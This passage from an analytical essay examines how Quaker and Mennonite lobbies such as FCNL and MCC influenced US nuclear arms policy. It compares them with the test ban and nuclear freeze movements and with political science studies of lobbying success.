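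Eshleman singles out Patricia Erb among the witnesses MCC brought to Washington. The Argentine military had abducted and tortured Erb, a missionary's daughter, in 1976. A committee can get an estimate of human rights abuses from a think tank, but a witness like Erb can also answer its questions. Three of the nine church groups that answered Eshleman's survey on testimony from field workers reported more of these visits to Washington each year than MCC did.

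Field workers also help decide what the office asks for. Amstutz reports in *Harrisonburg* that Rachelle Lyndaker Schlabach, the MCC office's director, said much of its work was talking to MCC workers around the world to settle which positions to take. These conversations also give lobbyists information that officials haven't already read in the newspapers.

The advantage is much greater on some arms questions than on others. Relief workers can describe what bombs, landmines and imported rifles do to the people they live among. One cause Hertzke came across in his interviews for Pew was a ban on exporting cluster bombs. But relief workers have no special knowledge of warhead design or the vibrations from an underground test. On nuclear weapons, a peace church lobbyist has to earn credibility by mastering the budget and the technical reports, as FCNL's David Culp seems to have done.

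Bad research can also waste the advantage. In *Introduction to Quaker Service at the Crossroads*, Fager (1988) agreed with many of AFSC's positions but judged much of its recent material on peace and justice to be shoddily researched and needlessly slanted. He made an exception for two AFSC books on the Arab-Israeli conflict, which he thought were careful and even-handed.

The other asset is that these lobbies make no money from the policies they recommend. Religious lobbyists know this is valuable. Most prefer to call themselves advocates, and Sojourners' *Religious Lobbying* (1995) describes most of them as keeping a critical distance from highly paid secular lobbyists. The peace church lobbies are not wholly disinterested, since MCC needed government licences to ship aid to some countries, and Mennonites lobbied for decades over a draft that could conscript their own sons. But a Quaker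 who opposes a missile has no business interest in the decision, and neither does his church. That may be a good reason for a senator who regularly hears from contractors to listen to him, though it is no reason to think he is right.

### How much of MCC's work concerned arms

Of the votes in MCC's voting records, 41% concerned defence, 31% domestic social and economic justice, 18% international justice and 10% other domestic issues. The defence share was 39% in the 1970s, rose to 47% between 1981 and 1988, when Congress was fighting over the MX missile and missile defence, and then fell to 37%. From the 1980s the office gave more space to the death penalty and gun control.

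The defence share overstates the attention to arms control, since it includes votes on wars and the draft. It also counts the votes that staff considered landmarks, not the time they spent on each issue. The office supported the peace tax fund, for example, but the fund never reached the floor of either chamber, so it could not appear in the records. If the staff's conversations with officials followed the same proportions as the records, talks about defence of every kind took between 2% and 6% of their time. Any influence MCC had on a particular nuclear weapon would therefore have come from a very small effort.

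### Whether the offices speak for their members

Critics most often say that church lobbies are to the left of their church members. This is clearly true of the Mennonites. In a 1989 survey, 71% of American Mennonites with a party preference were Republicans and 25% were Democrats. Mennonites had favoured George H. W. Bush over Michael Dukakis by 72% to 27% in 1988. Yet from 1989 to 1997 the average Republican in either chamber of Congress sided with MCC on only about 19% of the votes it selected. Only a fifth of Mennonites wanted higher welfare benefits. They were closer to MCC on the death penalty, which 40% opposed and 34% supported.

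The disagreement began before the office opened. In 1964, three leaders of the larger Mennonite body advised readers of a church magazine that, if they chose to vote, they should give most weight to civil rights and nuclear warfare. Most readers who wrote in objected. Some saw the advice as an endorsement of the Democrats, and others opposed voting or thought different issues mattered more.

Reviewers disagree about how often religious lobbies fail to represent their members. According to Bandow, a fellow of the libertarian Cato Institute, Hertzke found that lobbies of both left and right represented their members very poorly, because the members were far more divided than their leaders admitted. Bandow thinks it "fraudulent" for an office to claim to speak for millions of believers. According to a review in the conservative magazine Chronicles, Hertzke said that many religious lobbies reflected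 their members fairly closely and that the older Protestant denominations were the exception.

Hertzke answered that the lobbies together make Congress more representative, even if individual offices do not match their members, because they voice values that many Americans hold. That may be so, but it does not help a senator who wants to know what the Mennonites in his own state think. A better defence is that these offices have never worked only for American church members, but also speak for a theological tradition, for church institutions, and for workers and fellow believers abroad. J. Daryl Byler, who directed the MCC office, told Eshleman that its work was driven by "field experience, not by denominational statements". The relief workers' experience makes the office worth hearing, but it is also one reason why the office's views differ from those of church members.

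Mennonites do not seem to have minded much, since most approved of the office by 1989. But many may not have known what it was saying. Its newsletter had 1,256 subscriptions in 1997, and the six congressional districts with the most readers all contained Mennonite colleges, church offices or MCC's headquarters. The gap between the office's views on arms and those of Mennonites generally is partly guesswork, because neither of the two big surveys of Mennonite opinion, in 1972 and 1989, included a direct question about military spending.

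FCNL has a better answer to the charge than the others, because regional Quaker bodies choose most of its General Committee. AFSC's answer is worse, since Fager reports that only 15% of its staff were Quakers in 1985, that most of its $20 million budget came from non-Quakers, and that AFSC itself picked more than half the members of the corporation that formally governed it. AFSC attributed the falling number of Quakers to its efforts to hire a more diverse staff, since American Quakers were mostly white and middle-class. Fager called this a self-serving myth, pointing out that plenty of Quakers were women, gay or disabled and that most of the world's Quakers were not white.

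The gap also weakens the lobbies in Congress. Arms control usually needs Republican votes, and the Mennonite churches have many Republican members whom a Republican congressman would have reason to hear. These members would be a lobby's best messengers, but an office that has lost touch with them can't call on them.

### Pacifists, deterrence and adversaries

Reinhold Niebuhr, the American theologian who gave up pacifism in the 1930s, made the classic Christian case against it. He argued that love alone will not restrain an aggressor, because people and nations are sinful, and that a country that renounces force may have to submit to tyranny. He had some respect for Christians who refused to fight but offered the state no alternative policy, as Mennonites traditionally did. He objected to pacifists who presented nonviolence as a policy for governments. By that standard, the Mennonites' position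 became harder to defend when they opened a lobbying office.

For nuclear weapons, the objection is about deterrence, which means threatening to retaliate in order to stop an enemy from attacking. If deterrence keeps the peace, people who want to abolish the weapons could make war more likely. The peace churches usually reply that threatening to kill millions of civilians is wrong even if it prevents war. A senator who doesn't share their faith may not accept that argument.

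A more practical reply is that most of what the offices requested would have left deterrence in place. The United States could still retaliate under a test ban, a freeze or the limits in New START, which its own military leaders supported. A lobbyist who is wrong about deterrence can still be right that a particular warhead is a waste of money. But this reply does not cover FCNL's opposition to NATO in 1949 or its support for some disarmament steps that would not wait for other countries. FCNL's judgement of adversaries matters a great deal on those questions.

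Guenter Lewy, a political scientist who escaped Nazi Germany as a boy, thought pacifists had judged their adversaries very badly. His *Peace and Revolution* (1988) covers AFSC and three secular or interfaith peace groups, but not FCNL or MCC. He charged, in words quoted by *Chronicles*, that most pacifist groups had come to "defend the moral legitimacy of armed struggle". According to *Publishers Weekly*, he thought the groups were torn between nonviolence and the wish to liberate oppressed people, especially in the Third World. Bandow writes in a review of the book that leading pacifist groups hailed North Vietnam's military victory in 1975, and that only a few activists condemned the offensive.

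Lewy's complaint is nearly the reverse of Niebuhr's. He thought these groups had stopped practising pacifism, and Reason's *Pacifism Without Principles* stresses that he did not oppose pacifism as such. He had been active in the peace group SANE, according to Fager, when it was supporting the Limited Test Ban Treaty, so his book is hardly a case against arms control.

Even Fager, who edited a book of mostly Quaker replies, thought Lewy's facts held up rather well, and he found some of what they revealed about AFSC shameful. In 1977 Kenneth Boulding, a well-known Quaker economist, had held a one-man silent vigil outside AFSC's headquarters to protest its response to events in Vietnam after the war, but the vigil changed nothing.

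But Fager rejected Lewy's claim that AFSC's work against the war had helped to cause the suffering that followed, including the Cambodian genocide. He argued that more years of fighting might have killed still more people, and that American bombing and the overthrow of Prince Sihanouk had done more than any protester to bring the Khmer Rouge to power. He also thought Lewy defined pacifism too narrowly, as only a refusal to fight. Quakers had long tried to stop other people's wars as well. In 1854 a British Quaker delegation visited the tsar to try to prevent the Crimean War, and its members faced attacks on their patriotism when they returned.

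Lewy's case depends on AFSC having had great influence, since he thought it helped break the country's will to win. FCNL makes a similar assumption when it says Snyder's work against military aid hastened the war's end. Lewy and FCNL disagree about whether this influence was good, but both have a reason to exaggerate what a few hundred pacifists could do.

Lewy's strongest evidence concerns AFSC's sympathy for revolutionary movements. This has little bearing on whether Congress should have funded the bunker buster, but it does matter for trust. A lobbyist who excuses one side's violence will struggle to persuade a doubtful senator that he has judged the other side's intentions fairly.

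### Compromise and religious witness

Some Mennonites feared what lobbying would do to the church. In 1951 Guy Hershberger, one of their leading writers on peace, said that a church-run lobbying organisation "would be a perversion" of the church's proper role. By early 1968 he reluctantly supported a Washington office, provided it spoke only on moral questions on which the church was united.

The office soon found it hard to keep that rule and another about allies. Under guidelines from 1977, it was to join coalitions "rarely and slowly", but it needed other groups' help to gather information and be heard, and the heads of the religious offices began meeting every month. It also endorsed half-measures, such as a freeze on military spending.

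Bandow argues that such lobbying makes the church one more interest group. He says the Bible does not settle whether most bills are right, so church lobbyists end up promoting a secular ideology and people stop hearing the religious message. He cites Hertzke's own view that churches influence policy most powerfully through the culture, by teaching people moral restraint and their duties to one another.

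Elmer Neufeld, who had worked in Washington in the early 1950s, accepted part of this, though he argued for speaking to officials. He warned that Christians who entered politics should expect compromises, uncertainty and disagreement. A relief agency that feeds refugees but keeps silent about the bombs that displaced them has also compromised. Neither side can easily prove its case, because nobody has measured how much religious authority a church loses when its staff endorse a bill.

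Repeating secular arguments also hurts the church lobbies politically, and this harm is easier to see. The staff member who called the lobbies a joke complained that secular liberals would agree with everything they stood for, and asked why they should be religious at all. A senator learns little from a church that repeats what a secular group told him the day before. After more than a decade in Washington, Byler (2006) set out four criteria for Mennonite advocacy in *Anabaptist Advocacy*, and the first was that it be rooted in faith. His office stated its full objection to arms transfers alongside its support for a partial limit, which at least let an official know both what the church believed and what it would settle for.

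## Historical comparisons with mass movements

Peace church lobbyists settled for half-measures partly because they had few voters behind them. Far larger numbers of Americans took up the same causes twice during the Cold War, campaigning to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere from 1957 to 1963 and to freeze the American and Soviet arsenals from 1980 to 1984. Each campaign ended within a few years, while FCNL has kept its office open for more than eighty. AFSC resembled both, since it employed permanent staff, as a lobby does, but used many of them to rouse the public.

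### The campaign against atmospheric testing

In 1955 AFSC published *Speak Truth to Power*, a 70-page pamphlet by a committee of pacifists. Its previous pamphlet on the Cold War had dealt only with relations between governments, but this one rejected violence altogether and argued that constant preparation for war was destroying American democracy. AFSC later printed another 25,000 copies and sent a play based on the pamphlet on two national tours. In 1959 it put 49% of its cash donations into changing American foreign policy and 23% into relief and development abroad.

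AFSC did much of its peace work through weekend conferences. Lawrence Scott, who ran peace education in its Chicago office, thought this was too much talk. He resigned in the spring of 1957, published his resignation letter under the title "Words Are Not Enough", and set off the meetings that produced two new groups, the Committee for Nonviolent Action and SANE. The Committee, which was mostly Quaker, broke the law in protest. That August, Scott and ten others illegally entered the nuclear test site in Nevada. AFSC can therefore claim some credit for SANE, but Scott, who did the most to link the two organizations, had just left AFSC in frustration.

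The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) grew out of an April 1957 meeting in Philadelphia led by Norman Cousins, the editor of the Saturday Review. According to Alexander Scott (2024), in *National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE)*, it began as an informal venture and became permanent because it was so popular. A newspaper advertisement that November, with Eleanor Roosevelt among its sponsors, brought in many members and donations. By the middle of 1958, SANE had about 25,000 members and more than 100 chapters. That August, the United States followed the Soviet Union in suspending tests, and the two agreed to negotiate in Geneva.

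Members of Congress then accused SANE of harbouring communists, and SANE's leaders found that some of its members did have communist ties. Congress eventually cleared the leadership, but by then membership had fallen drastically and prominent sponsors had resigned.

Quakers kept demonstrating. About 1,000 held a vigil at the Pentagon in November 1960, and the next Easter about 3,000 people came to Washington and another 20,000 joined local vigils. AFSC was cautious. When Lawrence Scott planned another Washington vigil for 1961, its board let regional committees endorse the event but barred national staff from working on it.

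Women who had lost patience with the existing groups organised the largest protest of this period. On 22 September 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing, Dagmar Wilson held a small meeting at her home in Washington. Her group spread the word through telephone trees and chain letters, and on 1 November women in 60 cities went on a one-day strike for peace. Robinson (2021), in *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*, gives the usual figure of 50,000 strikers, but this was the organisers' estimate. Amy Swerdlow, a member who became the group's historian, could not verify it.

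Women Strike for Peace mainly called for an end to nuclear testing. It explained the danger by warning that children were drinking milk containing strontium-90 from fallout, and some parents sent their children's baby teeth to laboratories to be tested for it. Many of the strikers had belonged to SANE and found it hierarchical and slow. They kept no membership list, so the House Un-American Activities Committee had none to seize, but it still summoned 14 of them in December 1962. Supporters brought children and handed roses to the witnesses, and the congressmen ended up looking foolish.

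The women also did a lot of ordinary lobbying. Swerdlow described an "uninterrupted stream of visits" to members of Congress and officials, and 50 of the women went to Geneva in 1962 to argue for a test ban at the disarmament talks. A senator who met both a Quaker lobbyist and a delegation of these mothers in the same month might not have known which had influenced him.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed in 1963. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and the chemist Linus Pauling with persuading Kennedy to support it, and not "the arms controllers inside government". His account is strong evidence because he had watched Kennedy decide and was crediting outsiders over his own colleagues. FCNL has no evidence this strong for its influence on any treaty it supported. James Goodby, who had worked at the disarmament agency, credited leaders and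 diplomats instead. Both men may be partly right, since Wiesner was explaining why Kennedy wanted a treaty and Goodby how the negotiators agreed on a text.

### The nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, had the idea that started the second wave. While working at a research institute in Stockholm, she learned that talks on a complete test ban had broken down because the United States insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would allow only three. She wondered why they had not settled on five.

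By 1979 AFSC and two other peace groups were asking the United States alone to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* recounts that Forsberg told activists at a meeting that December to make the same demand of both superpowers, saying most Americans would then agree with them. The three groups and Forsberg's institute published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* quotes the Call as asking both countries for an "immediate, mutual freeze" on the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

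AFSC thus gave Forsberg an audience, endorsements and a campaign already under way, and she changed the campaign's demand in a way that made it popular. The new campaign kept some distance from the older peace groups, turning down offers of office space on the East Coast and setting up its headquarters in St. Louis. AFSC's sympathy for left-wing revolutionaries, which Guenter Lewy later attacked, would have been awkward to explain in the Midwest.

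Voters first considered the nuclear freeze proposal in western Massachusetts. In WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, an organiser recalls starting work on the referendum in January 1980, when local activists still called their proposal a moratorium. That November it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. The national leaders had been dismayed that it was on the ballot so early, because they planned to win over peace groups first, then major interest groups and the general public, and enter elections last.

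After that the campaign grew quickly. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed a freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York, about 300 times as many as lobbied with FCNL in all of 2025. That autumn, freeze proposals won in nine of the ten states that voted on them and in all but three of the cities and counties. In five polls from 1983, an average of 72% of Americans supported a freeze and 20% opposed it.

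The Reagan administration took the nuclear freeze campaign seriously enough to organise against it. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, chaired a group of officials from the Pentagon, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies, and told its members to travel the country speaking against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. No administration is known to have organised a similar effort against FCNL.

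The freeze campaign had a harder time winning over Congress than voters. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield, a longtime friend of FCNL, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The House passed one in the spring of 1983, but the Republican Senate defeated a similar resolution. Even if the Senate had passed it, Reagan, who did not want a freeze, would still have been in charge of negotiations.

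The campaign may have had more effect on weapons funding. In December 1982 Congress refused to fund immediate production of the MX, a large new missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the freeze movement with stimulating this revolt and called it the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. But they wrote within weeks of the votes, and the votes only delayed the funding.

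The Democrats put the nuclear freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election badly. News coverage of the freeze had already fallen off after 1983. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE.

| | Test ban campaign | Nuclear freeze | FCNL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1957 to 1963 | 1980 to 1984 | Since 1943 |
| Size | About 25,000 SANE members in 1958, and perhaps 50,000 strikers in 1961 | Nearly a million people at one rally | A network of some 80,000, of whom about 3,250 lobbied in 2025 |
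| Demand | End nuclear tests | Halt testing, production and deployment on both sides | Many, from a test ban to lower military spending |
| Result | A treaty that allowed only underground tests | No freeze, but treaties to reduce weapons from 1987 | Congress agreed to some narrow requests but kept raising military spending |

### What the crowds changed

Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to protest. Wittner makes the largest claims. In *The Power of Protest*, he attributes the world's nuclear restraint since 1945 to "a massive grassroots campaign" across many countries. This probably credits protest with too much, since governments also feared retaliation and many had allies to protect them. His narrower claims are easier to check. According to a Wilson Center summary of a talk he gave there, he credited public pressure for Eisenhower's pause in testing in 1958 and for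 Kennedy's treaty.

Wittner has good evidence about timing in Reagan's case. In April 1982, soon after Kennedy and Hatfield acted, Reagan began to say repeatedly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to Moscow and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Historians rarely find stronger evidence of a president linking a policy to public pressure, but by "things" Reagan may have meant relations with Moscow.

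Wittner also relies on Mikhail Gorbachev's statement that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Gorbachev met leaders of the Western peace movement often, stopped Soviet tests without waiting for the United States, and signed the treaty that removed medium-range missiles from Europe. He had other reasons for this, including a weak economy, and he stood to gain from flattering people who were pressing Western governments.

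National Institute for Public Policy (2025) raises a related objection, that disarmament activism is much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships, so campaigners could weaken their own side without affecting its adversaries. Forsberg's insistence on a mutual freeze was a fair answer, since the United States would have stopped only if the Soviet Union did too. Gorbachev's example suggests that activists can sometimes influence a dictatorship's leader as well, but it would be rash to count on another leader like him.

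In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Jeffrey Knopf (2018) reaches a more limited conclusion about both waves. He argues that protest can strongly influence whether governments negotiate and on what subject. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred other proposals until protest at home and abroad convinced his administration that testing had to come first. Reagan planned to delay talks until he had finished modernizing the American arsenal, but he began them earlier under pressure from the freeze movement, and his officials hurried to prepare their own proposals.

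Knopf found that protesters had little influence over the details once serious negotiations began. Outside groups could matter again when a treaty reached the Senate, if they worked with a president who wanted it approved. In a statistical test reported in *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he also found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek strategic arms talks.

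In Knopf's account, mass movements and lobbies play different roles. FCNL's best opportunities have come late in the process, with a spending bill, an amendment or a vote on a finished treaty. Nothing in its history suggests that it ever made a reluctant president start negotiating. Knopf's findings suggest that neither kind of group has much say in the large middle part of the process, when diplomats settle what a treaty will limit.

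David Meyer, a sociologist at the University of California, Irvine, focuses on how governments calm protest. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), an article on the end of the nuclear freeze movement, he argues that the American system divides power among so many bodies that dissenters always have somewhere to take part, often without much effect. A movement that can testify, lobby and campaign for candidates in many places soon fragments. He calls the parts of this process marginalization, depoliticization and institutionalization.

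But Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that Reagan restored arms control in response to the freeze movement, and that this gave Gorbachev room for reforms that helped to end the Cold War. He also points out that activists nearly always ask for more than they get. For instance, the military ended up with fewer MX missiles than planners had proposed, partly because people had campaigned for none.

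Meyer also warns against relying on what officials say. Political leaders dislike admitting that protesters influenced them on national security, so interviews and memoirs tend to understate a movement's effect. This makes Wiesner's remark about Women Strike for Peace more valuable as evidence than congressional staff's praise for FCNL's Edward Snyder.

Other explanations give most of the credit to leaders and events. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments in 1962, and treaties became much easier after Gorbachev took power. Some historians see the 1963 treaty and its successors as the superpowers' response to shared worries about their standing at home and among their allies. Protest may still have had an influence under that last explanation, since governments were aware of it and it could have added to their worries.

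The treaty on medium-range missiles shows how hard it is to choose between these accounts. In the early 1980s millions of Europeans marched against American and Soviet missiles, but NATO deployed its own anyway in 1983. Four years later the two superpowers agreed to remove them all. In *Peace Movements and Policy*, Cortright (2024) remembers telling a glum meeting of German Greens that they should claim the treaty as their own, since both sides had accepted the demand on their placards. A defender of NATO could reply that Moscow agreed only because NATO had missiles to bargain with. Protest may have spread the idea of zero missiles, while deployment gave the Soviet Union a reason to accept it.

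It is easier to find outsiders who credit the two movements with influence than outsiders who credit the lobbies. The hardest thing to show is that other forces would not have been enough without them, and the evidence for this is only slightly stronger for the movements than for the lobbies. The case for the movements' influence is strongest for the timing and subject of negotiations and much weaker for the content of the treaties.

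### Keeping a movement alive between waves

Movements against nuclear weapons go through long quiet periods. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* says resistance declined dramatically from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s. Activists were tired, many thought the test ban and better relations with Moscow had ended the danger, and they had turned their attention to the Vietnam War. The late 1940s had been another low point. An interview in Waging Nonviolence (2017) explains that people then saw little hope of eliminating the weapons and feared being called subversives.

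Sociologists call such a period abeyance. Verta Taylor developed the idea in 1989 from the American women's movement, which had few supporters between the Second World War and the 1960s. She argued that the National Woman's Party, a small group of committed veterans, kept feminism going through those years and connected one wave to the next. Suzanne Staggenborg similarly found that abortion-rights organisations with paid staff and formal procedures were better at lasting through years of low support, though volunteers tended to start groups and invent tactics.

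If the peace churches did this for arms control, their organisations should have survived the quiet years and then passed something useful to the next wave of activism. AFSC did both. It was active in 1955, before SANE existed, and by 1979 it was campaigning for something close to a freeze. SANE fits less neatly. In 1967 it lost its executive director and other leaders in a quarrel over Vietnam, then shrank badly and turned to the issue of antiballistic missiles. But it was still operating when the freeze movement arrived, and it recovered as that movement grew.

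FCNL clearly survived, but there is much less evidence that it passed on its contacts or knowledge to the freeze campaign. Its lobbyists could have taught freeze organisers how an appropriations bill works or introduced them to congressional staff. Letters between FCNL and the campaign from 1981 or 1982 might show whether they did. The friendship with Hatfield is suggestive, but he may not have needed anyone to bring him Forsberg's idea.

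Surveys of peace groups show a severe slump after the freeze. Colwell and Bond's *American Peace Movement Organizations* (1994) reports responses from more than 400 groups in 1988 and from nearly 250 of them again in 1992. Among the smaller groups, median annual spending fell from $6,250 to $2,800, and median membership fell from 63 to 45. The larger groups' median membership fell by a third, to 1,000, but their median spending rose from $85,000 to $110,700. Inflation and the loss of weaker groups from the second survey may explain some of that rise.

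Colwell and Bond expected that many young groups would disappear and that older ones might keep an infrastructure for the next surge. They also found that religious people and groups were the only large constituency in the movement. Churches meet every week whether or not anyone is worried about nuclear war, so a peace group based in them does not have to rebuild its audience for each surge. The dissertation *Why Social Movements Become Sustained* argues that organisations survive better when they make decisions through a community, because this builds trust and slows burnout. FCNL consults congregations every two years, which fits that description well.

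Abeyance explains less about how the waves began. Lawrence Scott left AFSC before helping to start SANE. The women who called the 1961 strike had lost patience with SANE. Forsberg came from arms research, and her main contribution was to change what AFSC and its allies asked for. The older organisations kept people, money and ideas together, but someone had to be dissatisfied with them before large numbers joined. A lobby that is good at preserving a position for decades may be slow to notice that a different version of that position would be far more popular.

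### Whether organisation weakens protest

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued nearly the opposite of Taylor in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). They studied movements of unemployed people, industrial workers, Black southerners and welfare recipients in the United States, and concluded that poor people won concessions by causing disruption through strikes, riots and sit-ins. They thought organisers who used the unrest to build permanent membership groups wasted the opportunity, because such groups depended on the goodwill of the powerful and steered people away from disruption. On this theory, a durable lobby could do more harm than good during a wave of protest.

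In one case from the test ban years, an organisation did muffle protest at just the wrong time. In 1961 every major peace group endorsed Turn Toward Peace, a campaign to set up a peace group in every American community, though only AFSC and SANE gave it significant resources. Norman Thomas, who chaired it and sat on SANE's board, insisted on central control so that leftists and pacifists could not capture it. When the United States resumed atmospheric tests in 1962, Turn Toward Peace refused to condemn them because it hoped to keep the support of a few union leaders. The most effective objector worked for another organisation, AFSC. Stewart Meacham, its national peace secretary, pushed for AFSC to withdraw, which effectively destroyed the campaign.

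Robinson, who worked in disarmament advocacy for many years, makes a milder version of the complaint about recent decades. She thinks the field has become the business of a small professional community that has lost much of the urgency of Women Strike for Peace. FCNL's nuclear lobbyists belong to that community. But the urgency may have faded first, leaving only the professionals still working on disarmament.

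Critics say much the same about the nuclear freeze campaign. Cortright, who took part in the movement, says its organisers had planned to build local support before entering national politics. When members of Congress introduced their own freeze bills, the campaign could hardly ignore them. It later supported candidates in the 1984 elections, and the historian Henry Maar thinks Reagan's victory did the campaign "irreparable damage".

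Cortright disagrees, because some of the movement's gains came later. After the marches stopped, activists lobbied Congress to cut funding for the MX and missile defence, and eventually to stop funding nuclear tests. The testing moratorium of 1992 met one of Forsberg's three demands ten years after the New York rally. Cortright has an interest in finding that the movement succeeded, and the end of the Cold War was much of the reason for the moratorium. But if lobbying had simply weakened the movement, it is hard to explain why Congress gave it more after the marches ended.

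Piven and Cloward's theory also fits these campaigns poorly. They wrote about poor people who had little to bargain with except disorder. The freeze worked through town meetings, petitions and referendums, with the support of nurses, mayors and most of the large churches, and it never had much disruptive power to lose. Some protesters broke the law over nuclear tests, but there were too few of them to stop a test.

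The protests against nuclear testing probably shrank more because of their success than because of how they were organised. Meyer argues that people stop marching once the government appears to be dealing with the problem, even if it has not solved it. After the 1963 treaty the superpowers tested more often than before, but they did so underground, where the tests did not threaten to contaminate milk. A lobby could not easily have kept the protests going after that, but it could keep asking for a complete ban, as FCNL did.

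### Substitutes or partners

If lobbies could replace mass movements, they should win about as often when no movement exists. Their record is mixed. Congress created the disarmament agency on 26 September 1961, four days after Dagmar Wilson's first meeting and before any women had gone on strike. It also cancelled the bunker buster and approved New START without a mass movement against nuclear weapons. But the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, when there was no mass movement either. Having a mass movement doesn't guarantee success, since the freeze failed in the Senate at the height of its popularity.

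When the lobby won without mass protest, a president or a powerful committee chairman already wanted what it wanted. In 1999 the president also supported the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but the Senate rejected it because the majority and the committee chairman were opposed. Mass protest seems to matter most when the people in charge are unwilling, as Reagan was in 1981. A small lobby has the least to offer in those cases, because it has no ally in power to help and too few voters to put pressure on officials.

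Movements in turn depend on permanent organisations, at least at the beginning and the end. Forsberg needed AFSC and its allies to publish and spread her proposal. Later, someone had to follow the MX missile through years of separate authorization and appropriation votes, which is tedious work for volunteers who joined to stop a nuclear war. Cortright describes many activists as moving back and forth between marching and lobbying. Meyer adds that groups on the same side also compete for members and money, and that this competition is easier to manage while a movement is growing. When a movement is shrinking, a donor who gives to FCNL may well stop giving to a local peace group.

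In the case of Iraq, mass protest and successful lobbying came more than two decades apart. More than 10 million people around the world marched against the invasion on 15 February 2003, but President Bush went ahead with it. FCNL and its allies did persuade Congress to repeal the law authorizing the invasion, but not until December 2025, long after the war had been fought.

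## Statistical studies and field experiments on lobbying

Case histories can't show how often lobbying works, because people mostly write up campaigns with memorable outcomes. Political scientists have tried to avoid this bias by taking a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on, or by randomly choosing which legislators a lobby contacted. None of these studies concerns peace churches or nuclear weapons, so applying them to FCNL takes some care.

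### The advantage of existing policy

In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 federal issues for four years. They drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, with more active ones more likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each what he or she had worked on most recently. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and recorded what had happened to each policy after two years and after four.

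| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policy did not change on about six in ten issues, even though lobbyists presumably avoid causes they think are hopeless. When policy did change, it usually changed a lot.

Part of the explanation is that Congress has little attention to spare. Advocates on more than 40% of the sides in these disputes complained of a lack of interest or support, which is a problem only for people who want something to happen. A bill can also fail at many points in either chamber. People defending a policy nearly always agree on what they want, but those seeking change were divided into rival camps on 22 of the issues.

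The figures offer some support for patient lobbying. Thirty of the 98 policies (31%) changed in the first two years, and ten of the remaining 68 (15%) changed in the next two. If, for illustration, 15% of the remaining policies kept changing every two years, an unchanged policy would take between eight and ten years to reach an even chance of changing. A permanent office can keep lobbying for that long, while few mass movements last that long.

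A policy can also change in a direction the lobby dislikes, and some policies hardly change at all. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of farm groups that had pushed for years to open trade with Cuba and won only small concessions. The proposed peace tax fund has been stalled for longer. On 62 of the 98 issues, lobbying began before the two-year period in which the researchers first studied the issue and continued after it. Lobbying for years is therefore normal in Washington and does not by itself distinguish FCNL from its opponents.

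Existing policy can help or hurt a peace lobby, depending on what the lobby requests. FCNL defended existing policy when it opposed universal military training, and arguably when it opposed the bunker buster, which the United States did not yet have. It challenged existing policy when it asked for a test ban treaty or a smaller Pentagon budget. Yearly appropriations make this distinction less clear because they give a weapon's opponents repeated chances to stop it, but most members of Congress treat last year's funding as the starting point.

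If FCNL was right that only four registered lobbyists worked on nuclear weapons in Congress, the issue would rarely appear in a sample weighted toward the busiest lobbying organisations. The general advantage of existing policy probably applies to nuclear weapons too, but the 60% figure may not.

### Money, allies and the president

Resources were a poor predictor of which side won. Baumgartner and colleagues compared the sides on each issue and found that the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on whether the resource was lobbying expenditure, campaign contributions, members, former officials or something else. None of these figures differed reliably from 50%. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

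Money may still be useful despite this. Rich groups attract rich opponents and often ally with poor ones on particular bills, so the two sides tend to have similar total resources. Wealthy interests may also have secured the policies they most wanted years earlier. A contractor whose missile is already in the budget looks inactive in a study of policy change, even though it benefits from existing policy.

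Nineteen of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where the people seeking change were much richer, and on one of the seven where the defenders of existing policy were much richer. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that a peace lobby with few allies may struggle to change policy against a united industry.

Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) gives a less cheerful reading of the same evidence, in which total spending on the two sides may cancel out while a few entrenched groups at the top still get the policies they prefer. Baumgartner and colleagues tested a similar idea using a magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies, and found that having more of them on a side did not help. But the listed lobbies opposed one another on 17 issues, and large weapons makers may be divided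 less often over the size of the defence budget.

The president mattered much more than money. In the researchers' model, defenders of existing policy had an 88% chance of keeping it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, and 29% if it was. Those seeking change had a 24% chance of getting at least some of it, but only 6% when the administration opposed them. These estimates rest on 12 issues in one case and 18 in the other, under two presidents, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the pattern fits FCNL's history, and it is discouraging for the current bills on nuclear testing and first use, which would have Congress restrict a president's powers.

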